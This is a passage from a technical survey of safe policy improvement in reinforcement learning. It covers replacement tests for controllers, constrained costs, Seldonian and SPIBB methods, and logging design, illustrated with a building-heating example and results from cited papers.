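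The target width of the confidence intervals halves in every phase, so the phases quickly get longer. Over $T$ rounds there are at most $\log_2(2T)$ phases, each with at most $K+1$ policy updates, so the total number of updates is of order $K\log T$. With ten alternatives and a million rounds, this is at most 220 updates, while earlier algorithms could need a number proportional to $T$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is of the same order as Conservative UCB's, and therefore close to the lower bound. But the proof covers only bandits, and each phase still includes blocks of rounds spent on an action that may turn out to be bad.

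Zhu and Kveton also improve on the common practice of mixing the current policy with random choices. Suppose a policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the operator wants to keep 80 per cent of its performance, knowing only that rewards aren't negative. Mixing in as many uniformly random choices as this limit allows gives the rarest action a probability of 0.205. Their method first reduces each probability by a fifth, to 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, and then gives the remaining 0.20 to the rarest actions, resulting in 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. The new policy is just as safe, because every action keeps at least 80 per cent of its original probability, and it provides better coverage for evaluating later candidates.

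### The price in recent experiments

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the reserve to learning from preferences, where the learner shows a user two items and observes only which one the user prefers. It measures safety as the total utility of the better item in each pair, divided by the baseline item's total. One conservative algorithm kept this ratio at or above 0.991, with 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained version. Always showing the baseline item produced 3.5 times the conservative algorithm's regret.

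In a second pair of algorithms, the constraint increased regret by more. The unconstrained version started at an average ratio of 0.862 and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds. The conservative version stayed at or above 1.014, but with 2.69 times the regret. As in the Mountain Car experiment, the results depend partly on tuning. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* used separate simulations to choose the confidence margin widths that gave the lowest regret while still satisfying the condition. A company with only its live website would have no such simulations for tuning.

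## What does the test guarantee when there are constraints?

In the hotel's reward, comfort, energy use and valve movement all count towards one number. A candidate can therefore pass the test by saving a lot of energy while leaving the rooms cold for longer. An operator who would not accept this at any price has to take the cold hours out of the reward and limit them separately. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each of $k$ costs has its own limit $d_i$:

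$$\max_\pi\;V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\;\text{ for }i=1,\dots,k$$

Here $V_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$ over one episode. In the building, a cost could be the number of hours per day below 18 °C, with a limit of one hour.

Learning algorithms often solve this problem by penalising the cost. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which maximises $V(\pi)-\lambda(V_C(\pi)-d)$ and raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ whenever the cost is above the limit $d$. The best policy often has a cost very close to the limit, because reducing the cost further sacrifices reward. Such a policy will usually fail a test of the same limit. Suppose the limit is a violation in 10 per cent of episodes and the evaluator has 1,000 episodes produced by the candidate itself. The candidate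 then needs a true violation rate of about 8.5 per cent to pass half the time at an error level of 5 per cent. The learner should therefore aim for a stricter limit than the one in the test.

### Three rules for adopting a candidate

One possible rule is to adopt a candidate only if none of its costs is higher than the incumbent's. Another is to compare the costs with fixed limits and ignore the incumbent. A joint rule also requires a better return.

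A fixed limit and a comparison with the incumbent can give opposite answers. Suppose the limit is one cold hour a day. If the incumbent averages 0.4 cold hours and the candidate 0.7, the candidate meets the limit but fails the comparison. If the incumbent averages 1.6 and the candidate 1.3, the candidate fails the fixed limit, so the building keeps the controller that leaves it cold for longer.

The operator can avoid both results by using the larger of the two numbers, the limit or the incumbent's cost, as the threshold:

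| Cold hours, incumbent | Cold hours, candidate | No higher than the incumbent's | Within the limit of 1 hour | Within the larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | reject | adopt | adopt |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | reject | reject | reject |
| 1.6 | 1.3 | adopt | reject | adopt |
| 1.6 | 0.9 | adopt | adopt | adopt |

While the incumbent is over the limit, the operator should also drop any requirement for a better return. A controller that keeps the rooms warmer will usually use more energy, so the joint rule could reject a controller that would fix the violation. If no candidate passes, keeping the incumbent is no longer a safe default, so the operator needs another fallback, such as an older controller with a known record.

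Limits can also change after training. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to train a single policy that adapts to any cost limit the operator selects, and to keep it safe with high probability during both training and operation. In a replacement test, such a policy is a different controller at each limit, with its own costs.

### Letting the user define bad behaviour

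The comparison with the incumbent's costs is part of a wider approach that Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies one or more measures $g_i$ of undesirable behaviour, with zero as the highest acceptable value, and an error level $\delta_i$ for each. If $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns from data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

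$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i$$

The probability is over the data, as in the 2015 method. That method fits the definition of a Seldonian algorithm because it treats a fall in return as the only undesirable behaviour. A Seldonian algorithm may also output "no solution found".

For reinforcement learning, the user only has to recognise a bad episode, for example by scoring it −1 and every other episode 0. Given a short list of $l$ candidates, the 2019 algorithm computes an upper bound on the incumbent's average score and a lower bound on each candidate's. It divides the error level by $l+1$ so that all the bounds can hold at once. A candidate counts as safe if its lower bound is at least as high as the incumbent's upper bound, and the algorithm selects the safe candidate with the highest estimated return. It does not test whether that return is better than the incumbent's.

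Thomas and colleagues tried the Seldonian algorithm on simulated insulin dosing, with low blood sugar as the undesirable behaviour. A standard learner often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though the reward penalised it. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The simulation drew a dosing policy at random once per day, so the importance weights did not multiply over the day's decisions.

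Later work applies the same approach to other kinds of harm. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) gives expected collisions as an example of a cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model on part of the data, uses the rest to compute an upper bound on unsafe behaviour, and returns the model only if the bound is at most zero.

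### No worse on any objective

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline, the policy that produced the log, on every objective separately. Within that constraint, the learner maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, using weights chosen by the user. If the test checked only the weighted sum, a large gain on one objective could hide a loss on another.

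One method uses importance sampling and runs a t-test for each of the $d$ objectives at an error level of $\delta/d$. A second method uses a learned model. It allows large changes to the policy only where the log has plenty of data, and requires that no objective gets worse in any state according to the model.

On 100 random grid worlds with pits, and with between 10 and 2,000 logged trajectories, both methods kept the share of harmful changes below the allowed 10 per cent. A learner that simply maximised the weighted sum often failed, however much data it had. But the formal guarantee for the model-based method is weak. It allows each value to fall by up to

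$$\frac{\epsilon\,v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ controls how far the policy may move from the baseline and $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. With the discount of 0.99 in these experiments and $\epsilon=0.1$, the permitted loss is ten times $v_{\max}$, which is more than any policy could lose. The low failure rate is therefore an experimental result, not a consequence of the bound.

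Satija and colleagues also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The main reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The second objective penalised treatments that doctors had rarely given to patients in the same state. Doctors scored 64.8 on survival, with a rare-treatment penalty of 13.6. A learner that maximised survival alone scored an estimated 97.7, but with a penalty of 27.6. The model-based method, also set to maximise survival, scored 66.1 with a penalty of 13.4.

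The importance-sampling method scored 65.95, the same score the paper gives elsewhere for doctors on the test set, so it had probably kept the doctors' policy. When both objectives had equal weight, every method, including the learner without constraints, did much better than the doctors on both. In that case, choosing a better objective mattered more than the test. All these scores are off-policy estimates, and Satija and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that the policies are ready for patients.

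### Berducci and Grosu's algorithm

Both methods start from a fixed log. A system that keeps learning also needs its intermediate policies to be safe. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this much harder than guaranteeing the safety of the final policy. Berducci and Grosu address this problem by testing costs before every replacement.

The main example is a cart that must carry a balanced pole past a hanging obstacle. The pole has to tilt to get underneath, but it must never fall or touch the obstacle, and the cart must stay on its track. Each of these three requirements has a cost of 1 when the system violates it and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so the expected cost is the probability of failure, discounted by how late the failure happens. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a fall at step 200 counts only 13 per cent as much as one at the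 start. A candidate could therefore lower its measured cost by falling later, even if it fell just as often.

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It runs the incumbent and adds the episodes to the log, including the probability of each action.
2. It estimates each of the incumbent's costs and uses these estimates as thresholds. The operator can set fixed limits instead.
3. It splits the log into training and test data.
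4. It updates a copy of the incumbent several times, using either the training data or trajectories from a model fitted to them.
5. It multiplies each test episode's cost by its importance weight and computes an upper bound for each cost. If every bound is at or below its threshold, the candidate takes over. Otherwise the algorithm returns to step 4, up to $L$ times in all, and then keeps the incumbent.

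If $\bar X_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted costs in $n$ test episodes, the upper bound is

$$U_i=\bar X_i+t_{1-\delta/k,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt n}$$

If the means are normally distributed, each true cost exceeds its bound with probability at most $\delta/k$, so the chance that at least one of the $k$ costs does so is at most $\delta$. If none does, the candidate is no worse than the incumbent on any cost, because every bound is at or below the incumbent's cost.

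Berducci and Grosu tried the version without a model on a simpler task, in which the cart had to stay near a target and keep the pole balanced for 200 steps. They compared it with ordinary policy gradient, which makes the same kind of update without a test, over five runs at each of two learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.025, both methods improved, and ordinary policy gradient learned faster. At 0.25, the performance of ordinary policy gradient fluctuated widely, while the version with the test improved steadily from a random policy.

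The experiment shows that a test can protect against a badly chosen learning rate. It does not show how the method compares with other algorithms that handle constraints, and it left out the model-based version. Berducci and Grosu report learning curves, but not how many candidates passed the test or what share of those were worse.

### What the proof leaves out

The algorithm can test up to $L$ candidates on the same test data, but the proof covers only one test. Dividing $\delta$ by $L$ is enough to correct this, because the test results never influence the updates and the candidates therefore depend only on the training data and any randomness in the learner.

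Dividing the error level by the number of costs, however, is unnecessary. A candidate must pass every test to take over, so each test can use the full error level, as with the double test against the original controller and the latest incumbent. With three costs and ten attempts, the divisor should therefore be ten instead of three. This raises the margin from 2.13 to 2.58 standard errors, and offsetting the increase takes about 1.5 times as much data. Satija and colleagues' importance-sampling method has the same problem, because it divides by the number of objectives but does not correct for testing ten mixtures of a new policy and the baseline on the same data.

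Reusing the log leaves another gap in the guarantee. The algorithm keeps old episodes and splits the whole log again in each round, so an episode used to train the incumbent can later be used to test its successor.

Like the 2015 experiments, the proof treats an estimate of the incumbent's performance as exact. If the incumbent fails in 10 per cent of episodes and its failure rate is estimated from 100 episodes, the estimate will be 13 per cent or more about one time in five. A candidate that fails 12 per cent of the time would then count as an improvement. The 2019 Seldonian algorithm avoids this by putting a bound on the incumbent's score as well. A fixed limit also avoids it, because the incumbent's performance doesn't have to be estimated.

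Finally, the test guarantees only that costs don't rise. It doesn't check the return, so a controller that balances the pole but leaves the cart standing still far from the target, violating no constraints but earning no reward, could replace one that usually reaches the target. To guarantee that the new policy also has a higher return, the operator has to add a test on the return.

### When the log contains no violations

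The t-based bound fails when violations are rare, as in the earlier example of a rare large loss. If the test data contain no violations, the upper bound on the cost is zero. If the incumbent's cost is estimated from the same data, the threshold is zero too, and every candidate passes. The test therefore stops working once the incumbent has become fairly safe. The 2019 Seldonian algorithm has the same weakness if the user scores bad episodes −1 and all others 0.

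A log with no violations gives only a loose upper bound on how often a controller violates a limit. A controller that did so in 1 per cent of episodes would still have a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent, chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 violation-free episodes therefore show only that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 such episodes.

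Those figures apply when the candidate itself produced the episodes. In the two-action example, the candidate picks B 4.5 times as often as the incumbent does, so B has an importance weight of 4.5. The candidate's violation rate can therefore be up to 4.5 times the incumbent's, and 300 clean episodes from the incumbent only support a limit of 4.5 per cent. With ten decisions per episode, the largest weight is 3.4 million, and the same calculation gives no useful limit.

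Learned value functions have a related problem. Chen and colleagues found that most actions in logs for safe reinforcement learning have zero cost, so the fitted cost function predicts extremely low costs for nearly all of them. The learning algorithm they started from also assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, which made further learning too cautious. After they refitted the function with a form of fitted Q-evaluation, its estimates for unfamiliar actions tended to be too optimistic. They welcome this optimism because it encourages exploration, but in a replacement test it would favour the candidates the log has the least evidence about.

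### When the log lacks the candidate's actions

Importance sampling leaves out the outcomes of actions the incumbent never takes. This makes a candidate's non-negative returns look lower than they are, which is safe, but it also makes its costs look lower, which is unsafe.

Suppose the incumbent always picks A, which causes a violation 2 per cent of the time. The candidate picks A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9, and B causes a violation 30 per cent of the time. The candidate's true violation rate is 27.2 per cent, but the log contains no B's, so the expected estimate is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent. The candidate's violation rate therefore appears to be a tenth of the incumbent's when it is almost fourteen times as high.

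The remedy is to estimate how often the candidate avoids the cost. The evaluator divides each episode's cost by the largest possible cost, so that the result $c$ lies between 0 and 1. It then computes a lower bound on the average of $w(1-c)$ and subtracts that bound from 1. Since $1-c$ is never negative, missing episodes can only lower its estimate, which raises the estimated cost. The expected result is

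$$1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(1-c)]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wc]+\big(1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w]\big)$$

The last term is the share of the candidate's behaviour that cannot appear in the log, and the formula assigns all of it the maximum cost. In the example, the estimate becomes 0.2 + 90 = 90.2 per cent, so the candidate fails the test.

The same change helps with long episodes. Even when coverage is complete, a typical log of long episodes lacks the few with very large weights, so the ordinary cost estimate is close to zero, while the corrected one is close to the maximum. This error could occur with Berducci and Grosu's 200-step episodes, especially after large updates. Their results show no sign of it, but five runs are too few to rule it out.

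The bound is now looser, because the varying weights add noise even when the log contains no violations. The table shows the results of four methods on 300 episodes without a violation, at an error level of 5 per cent.

| Method | Upper bound, candidate's own episodes | Upper bound, two-action incumbent's episodes | Allows for missing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on weighted cost | 0% | 0% | no |
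| Exact bound times the largest weight | 1.0% | 4.5% | no |
| t-test on weighted $1-c$ | 0% | 17% | yes |
| Concentration inequality on weighted $1-c$ | 2.9% | 40% | yes |

The t-test still gives zero for the candidate's own episodes, because every weight is 1 and nothing varies. Only the concentration inequality avoids both problems, but it needs far more data to support a strict limit.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses an exact test that checks only whether each trajectory in a random sample from a fixed log went over its cost budget. Because the log is finite and the sample is random, the test needs no assumption about how costs are distributed. But it can only establish how many trajectories in that log were unsafe, and a new policy may behave differently.

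### Average days, bad days and single moments

A controller can pass a valid test of expected cost and still have very bad episodes. One controller might leave the rooms cold for an hour every day, while another leaves them cold for 24 hours once every 24 days. Both average one cold hour a day and meet the same limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy its algorithm runs during learning meets the expected-cost limit, but notes that individual trajectories may still exceed it.

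An operator who cares about bad days can change the cost. If a day costs 1 when it has more than three cold hours and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of such a day, and the usual test applies. Another option is to limit the average over the worst 5 per cent of days, known as the conditional value at risk. For a daily cost $C$ and any fixed number $\eta$, this average is at most

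$$\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,0)]}{0.05}$$

The evaluator can choose $\eta$ on the training data and bound the expectation on the test data. With $\eta=0$, the formula gives the exact value for the controller with the rare cold days, 20 hours. The controller with one cold hour every day has a value of one hour. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies any estimation error by 20, so limits on rare events need much more data.

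The error level $\delta$ concerns the chance that an unlucky log leads to the wrong decision, not the chance that a policy violates a constraint in a given episode. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts Seldonian guarantees with conformal risk control, which limits the average risk over possible logs as well as episodes. Suppose a method produces a policy with a 9 per cent violation rate from half of all logs and a 1 per cent rate from the rest. The method meets an average limit of 5 per cent, but half the time the operator gets a policy that breaks that limit. A Seldonian test with a small $\delta$ would rarely accept a policy with the 9 per cent rate.

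Some limits must hold at every step. A replacement test cannot guarantee this, because a finite log can show that violations are rare but not that they are impossible. Even a 1 per cent chance of a violation each day gives a 97 per cent chance of at least one in a year, if the days are independent. The test also cannot block a violation after it has approved a controller, so enforcing a limit at every step requires a filter like the hotel's.

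Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe the three parts of such a filter: a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback controller, and a rule for when to intervene. Most filters switch abruptly to the fallback. Their own design, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

$$\tilde a=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

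The weight $\lambda$ rises towards 1 as the danger increases. At $\lambda=0.8$, the random variation in the learner's commands falls to a fifth of its normal size. Cao and colleagues tested the design in simulations and on a real cart and pole. The formula for $\lambda$ limits the probability of an unsafe command in each state, but it approximates how the safety margin changes between the two commands. Even if the true limit were 0.1 per cent per step and the steps were independent, a building controller that makes 288 decisions a day would be allowed a violation on about one day in four.

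A filter may change the command that the controller proposes, so if the log records only the command the valve received, the evaluator may use the wrong action probabilities. The software should record the proposed command too. The evaluator can then treat the filter as part of the building and compute the weights from the proposals, provided that the candidate will run behind the same filter. If an engineer loosens the filter when replacing the controller, the old log won't show the effects of commands that the filter used to block.

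## Why does the test refuse good controllers, and what helps?

In the two-action example, the incumbent picks B in a fifth of its decisions, and the paired test needs 277 decisions for a 50% chance of passing the better candidate. If the incumbent picks B only once in a hundred decisions, B's importance weight rises from 4.5 to 90, and the test needs about 4,770 decisions. If it picks B once in a thousand decisions, the test needs about 47,400, and if it never picks B, no log is long enough. The candidate is the same in every case, and its lead over the incumbent grows from 0.14 to 0.18 because the incumbent picks B, the better action, less often.

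This is a deadlock because a controller that relies on B can't pass the test until the incumbent has tried B often enough, and the incumbent won't try B more often until a replacement passes.

An incumbent that acts with some randomness may still produce too little data for the test to accept a better controller. Suppose heating at four in the morning helps only if the valve stays open for ten decisions in a row, and the incumbent opens it with probability 0.01 each time. The chance of the full sequence is one in $10^{20}$, so even with an attempt every second it would occur about once in three trillion years. Exploration that fades has a similar effect. If the incumbent picks action B with probability $0.1/t^2$ at decision $t$, the expected number of times it picks B is about 0.16, however long it runs.

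A milder version of this problem affects every replacement test based on importance sampling. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that data from a single policy give precise estimates for similar policies and noisy estimates for others. Similar candidates therefore pass more easily, and once one is adopted, its data make policies similar to it more likely to pass. Learning can stay in one region of policy space while much better policies elsewhere keep failing the test.

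### Proposing smaller changes

The simplest response is to mix the candidate with the incumbent, as conservative policy iteration does, giving the incumbent a share $\beta$ of the mixture. If the incumbent produced the log, a decision with importance weight $w$ under the candidate has weight $\beta+(1-\beta)w$ under the mixture. At $\beta=0.9$, the weights in the two-action example move closer to 1, from 0.125 and 4.5 to 0.9125 and 1.35.

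With one decision per episode, mixing the candidate with the current controller gains nothing in a paired test, because the improvement shrinks as much as the noise and the test still needs 277 decisions. The mixture helps when episodes are longer. If each episode has ten independent decisions and the return is the share that succeed, the same normal approximation shows that the original candidate needs about 86 million episodes to pass half the time, while the mixture needs about 1,750. The mixture offers a tenth of the improvement, but once it is adopted, the system picks B more often and the next step of the same kind needs only about 1,390 episodes. Seven such steps cover just over half the distance to the original candidate.

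Cohen and colleagues kept 30 per cent of the earlier policy on a small grid, but 90 per cent on Mountain Car and on Acrobot, where the learner swings up a two-part pendulum. Smaller shares also worked on those two tasks but took many more rounds.

Mixing is wasteful because it treats all states and actions alike. A building's log may contain thousands of examples of two valve positions at noon but only three of a third. Having little data on the third is no reason to move slowly between the first two.

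### Copying the incumbent where the data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method from Laroche and colleagues, restricts the new policy only where the log has too few examples. It counts how often each action occurs in each state of the log. If a state-action pair has fewer than $N_\wedge$ examples, the new policy must give that action the same probability in that state as the baseline, the policy that collected the data. Among the remaining pairs, the learner can choose whichever actions look best in a model fitted to the log.

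Suppose that at six in the morning, with the rooms at 17 °C, the incumbent sets the valve to closed 10 per cent of the time, a quarter open 60 per cent, half open 25 per cent and fully open 5 per cent. After 200 visits to this state, the log has about 20, 120, 50 and 10 examples of these actions. With a minimum of $N_\wedge=15$ examples, SPIBB leaves the fully open position at 5 per cent and moves the other 95 per cent to whichever of the other three has the highest estimated value. SPIBB restricts changes action by action instead of accepting or rejecting a whole controller, and it keeps the incumbent's probability for any action with too few examples.

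The theorem covers systems with a finite list of states $\mathcal S$ and actions $\mathcal A$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy satisfies $V(\pi)\ge V(\pi_b)-\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_b)\big)$$

Here $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of any return and $\hat V$ is the value in the fitted model. The policy is "approximately safe" because it may be worse than the baseline by up to $\zeta$. The first term allows for model error, and the bracket subtracts the improvement the model predicts.

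Laroche and colleagues' main test was a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With $N_\wedge=20$, one of their settings, and $\delta=0.05$, the first term of $\zeta$ is 128, so the theorem permits a loss more than a hundred times larger than any possible return. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of every pair that the learner would change. Researchers tune $N_\wedge$ instead, and the evidence for safety at practical values comes from experiments.

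The evidence for SPIBB is fairly good. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs for each setting and averaged performance over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent. An ordinary learner improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were disastrous, sometimes even with very large logs. The log held only one or two examples of actions the baseline rarely took, and the learner based its plans on those lucky outcomes. SPIBB had to copy the baseline for such actions, and its worst runs stayed at or above the baseline except on the smallest logs with a low $N_\wedge$.

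A relaxed version did even better. It may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so in the heating example it could stop using the fully open valve. No theorem supports the relaxed version, however. It could also worsen the deadlock in a system that keeps learning, because an action with probability zero is never tried again. For this reason, Laroche and colleagues mention that its advantage may not hold over repeated rounds. The strict version keeps trying rare actions at the old rate, so their counts eventually pass the threshold. Neither version will try an action that the incumbent never takes.

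In the same experiments, high-confidence policy improvement was more cautious on small logs, came close to being safe and ended further from the best policy. The comparison is weak evidence of how the test performs at its usual strictness, because Laroche and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.9, the value that performed best. If $\delta$ means the same there as in the rest of their paper, this is an error level of 90 per cent.

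The two methods also fail under different conditions. The data that importance sampling needs can grow exponentially with episode length, whereas SPIBB's requirement grows with the square of the effective horizon if $V_{\max}$ stays fixed. But SPIBB needs a list of states, and importance sampling doesn't. To use SPIBB on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, Laroche and colleagues had to replace the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contained, and the theorem doesn't cover that version. With $N_\wedge$ of at least 8, the average over the worst tenth of 300 runs beat the baseline, while an unrestricted neural network did far worse than the baseline.

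### A safety proof that failed

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since one more example can turn a forbidden change into an unrestricted one. In 2019 Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes proposed Soft-SPIBB, which gives the learner a budget $\epsilon$ for changes in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)|\le\epsilon$$

The uncertainty $e(s,a)$ shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so Soft-SPIBB allows larger changes to well-sampled actions than to rare ones. It performed better than SPIBB, and "Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping" claimed that it was provably safe too.

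Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the claim does not hold. Its proof assumed that the average uncertainty one step ahead is always less than $1/\gamma$ times the current uncertainty, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a state has a single action that leads to one of two end states with equal probability. After 100 visits, each end state has about 50 examples, so its uncertainty is $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, times that of the first state. At a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows a ratio of only 1.05. In randomly generated problems, Scholl and colleagues found no log that satisfied the assumption everywhere at any discount factor above 0.6.

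Their repair adds a second condition. The log gives an estimate of how well each action turned out when the baseline controlled the rest of the episode, and in every state the new policy must choose actions that are, on average, at least as good by this estimate as the baseline's. The only way to lose value is then through errors in those estimates, and the budget limits how much the errors can matter. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

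$$\frac{\epsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The proof requires independent returns for each state and action, which overlapping stretches of one long log do not strictly provide.

Scholl and colleagues also tried a version without a proof, in which only increases in an action's probability use up the budget. It performed best in the SPIBB family on both their benchmarks. They tuned every method for performance in those comparisons, and the best setting for all the soft versions was $\delta=1$, which means zero confidence.

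Scholl and colleagues then tested the provable methods with settings that gave a meaningful guarantee. They used Wet Chicken, a task in which a boater tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. It has 25 positions and five actions. The incumbent scored 29.5, and the best possible score is 43.1. They chose $\epsilon$ so that the new policy could score at most 8 points less than the incumbent. With 5,000 logged steps, the worst 1 per cent of runs averaged 29.6, so the policy had barely changed. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a bound that accounts for how much the returns vary. None of the 10,000 runs broke its guarantee, which suggests that the bounds are much too loose. The test left out the original SPIBB because, for the same guarantee, it would have needed about two million examples of an action before it could change anything.

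Part of that number comes from the term $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ in the theorem, which allows for a step that could lead to any state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed it by treating each step as a series of yes-or-no questions: did the system go to the first state, and if not, to the second, and so on? A yes-or-no probability is easier to estimate than a whole distribution. The algorithm itself does not change, and the requirement becomes

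$$N_\wedge=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{8|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}$$

The two formulas require about 100 million and 21 million examples for a problem with 100 states, four actions, a discount of 0.95, returns up to 1, a permitted loss of 0.1 and $\delta=0.1$. A second method, based on the exact distribution of yes-or-no counts, needs fewer, but still more than 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible. The new bounds still helped in their experiments, where replacing a tuned $N_\wedge$ with the smaller one that gives the same formal guarantee let SPIBB start improving on the grid with about half the data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) continues work on the problem, as does *Deep SPI* (2025) for learned world models.

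### Spending some performance on better data

All these methods work with a fixed log. An operator who controls the system can also change what data goes into the log, by running a logging policy that tries neglected actions more often and performs only slightly worse. For one-decision problems, Zhu and Kveton's method gives the spare probability to the rarest actions.

The table applies it to the two-action example, keeping 95 per cent of the incumbent's probability for each action, and shows how many decisions the paired test needs to accept the better candidate half the time.

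| Incumbent picks B | Decisions, incumbent's own log | Logging policy picks B | Decisions, logging policy's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 277 | 24% | 239 |
| 1% | 4,767 | 6.0% | 829 |
| 0.1% | 47,387 | 5.1% | 962 |
| never | no number is enough | 5% | 980 |

As long as rewards are never negative, the logging policy earns at least 95 per cent of what the incumbent would. In this example it earns slightly more, because B is the better action. An incumbent that already tries B fairly often gains little from the change, but if the incumbent is deterministic, the test can never pass without the change and needs about a thousand decisions with it.

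An operator who already has rough limits on each action's reward can do better. Zhu and Kveton's method may then cut an action's probability further if the limits show that the other actions make up for it, and it finds the best such policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. They also bound the error of the resulting estimate for any one candidate by

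$$\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the logging policy's smallest action probability. In their three-action example, mixing in uniformly random choices therefore takes 1.6 times as much data as their design for the same error bound.

The design is meant to work for any candidate, so it can be a poor choice when the operator already has one in mind. If the candidate in that example always takes the second action, the general design lowers that action's probability from 0.3 to 0.26. Giving that action the whole spare share instead raises its probability to 0.44, with the same guaranteed performance. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Hanna, Thomas, Stone and Niekum that designs the logging policy around a known candidate, though without a safety limit. However, a log built for one candidate may be of little use for the next.

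Long episodes also make safe logging harder. If the logging policy keeps 95 per cent of the incumbent's probability for every action, a ten-decision episode keeps only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, of its probability. To guarantee 95 per cent of the incumbent's return over ten decisions, with no other knowledge of the system, the logging policy can reduce each action's probability by only about 0.5 per cent.

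### Running several certified controllers

Cohen and colleagues' method, diverse exploration, adds variety without adding untested actions. It trains one candidate on all the training data and several more on random resamples of that data, then tests each one. Every candidate that passes goes into service at the same time, and each produces an equal share of the next log.

Suppose two policies have passed. One picks B 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent, and the other does the reverse. If only the first runs, a later candidate that always picks B has a mean squared weight of 1.25, and one that always picks C has 5. If each policy runs half the time and the evaluator weights each decision by the policy that made it, both candidates have the average, 3.125. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, splitting the log between policies evens out the noise among candidates but doesn't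 reduce its average. The evaluator can reduce the average too by weighting the whole log by the average policy, as multiple importance sampling does, which lowers the mean squared weight to 2 for both candidates.

Diverse exploration needs different policies of similar quality. A heating system may well have them, such as starting early at low power and starting late at high power. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a four-by-four grid with an added diagonal move, which has few optimal policies but many different ones that are slightly worse. Over 50 runs, diverse exploration confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, against 22 for a version that ran one policy at a time. It succeeded in every run, while the single-policy version failed in five. Its total return over all rounds was higher than the single-policy version's by 12 per cent on the grid, 5 per cent on Mountain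 Car and 3 per cent on Acrobot. The advantage fades as policies approach the optimum, because they become more alike.

Errors stayed well below 5 per cent in all three tasks, but the test is lenient in several ways. Its correction for testing several candidates limits the expected share of bad policies among those accepted, not the chance of accepting any bad policy. It keeps the old test data after an adoption, as Daedalus2 does. It also uses a lower confidence bound on the average return of all the policies so far as its baseline, so a candidate can pass even if it is worse than the current ones.

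### New items in a recommender system

A music service adds songs every week that its current policy has never recommended, so each new song is an action with no data. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies what a replacement test does in this situation.

Their first method, Safe OPG, trains a policy on half the log and uses the other half to compute the lower bound from high-confidence policy improvement. If the bound is below 95 per cent of the current policy's average reward, training pulls the policy back towards logged choices that earned a reward. This pull weakens if the bound is above that threshold. Training is therefore guided repeatedly by the second half of the log, although the bound is valid only for a policy chosen without those data.

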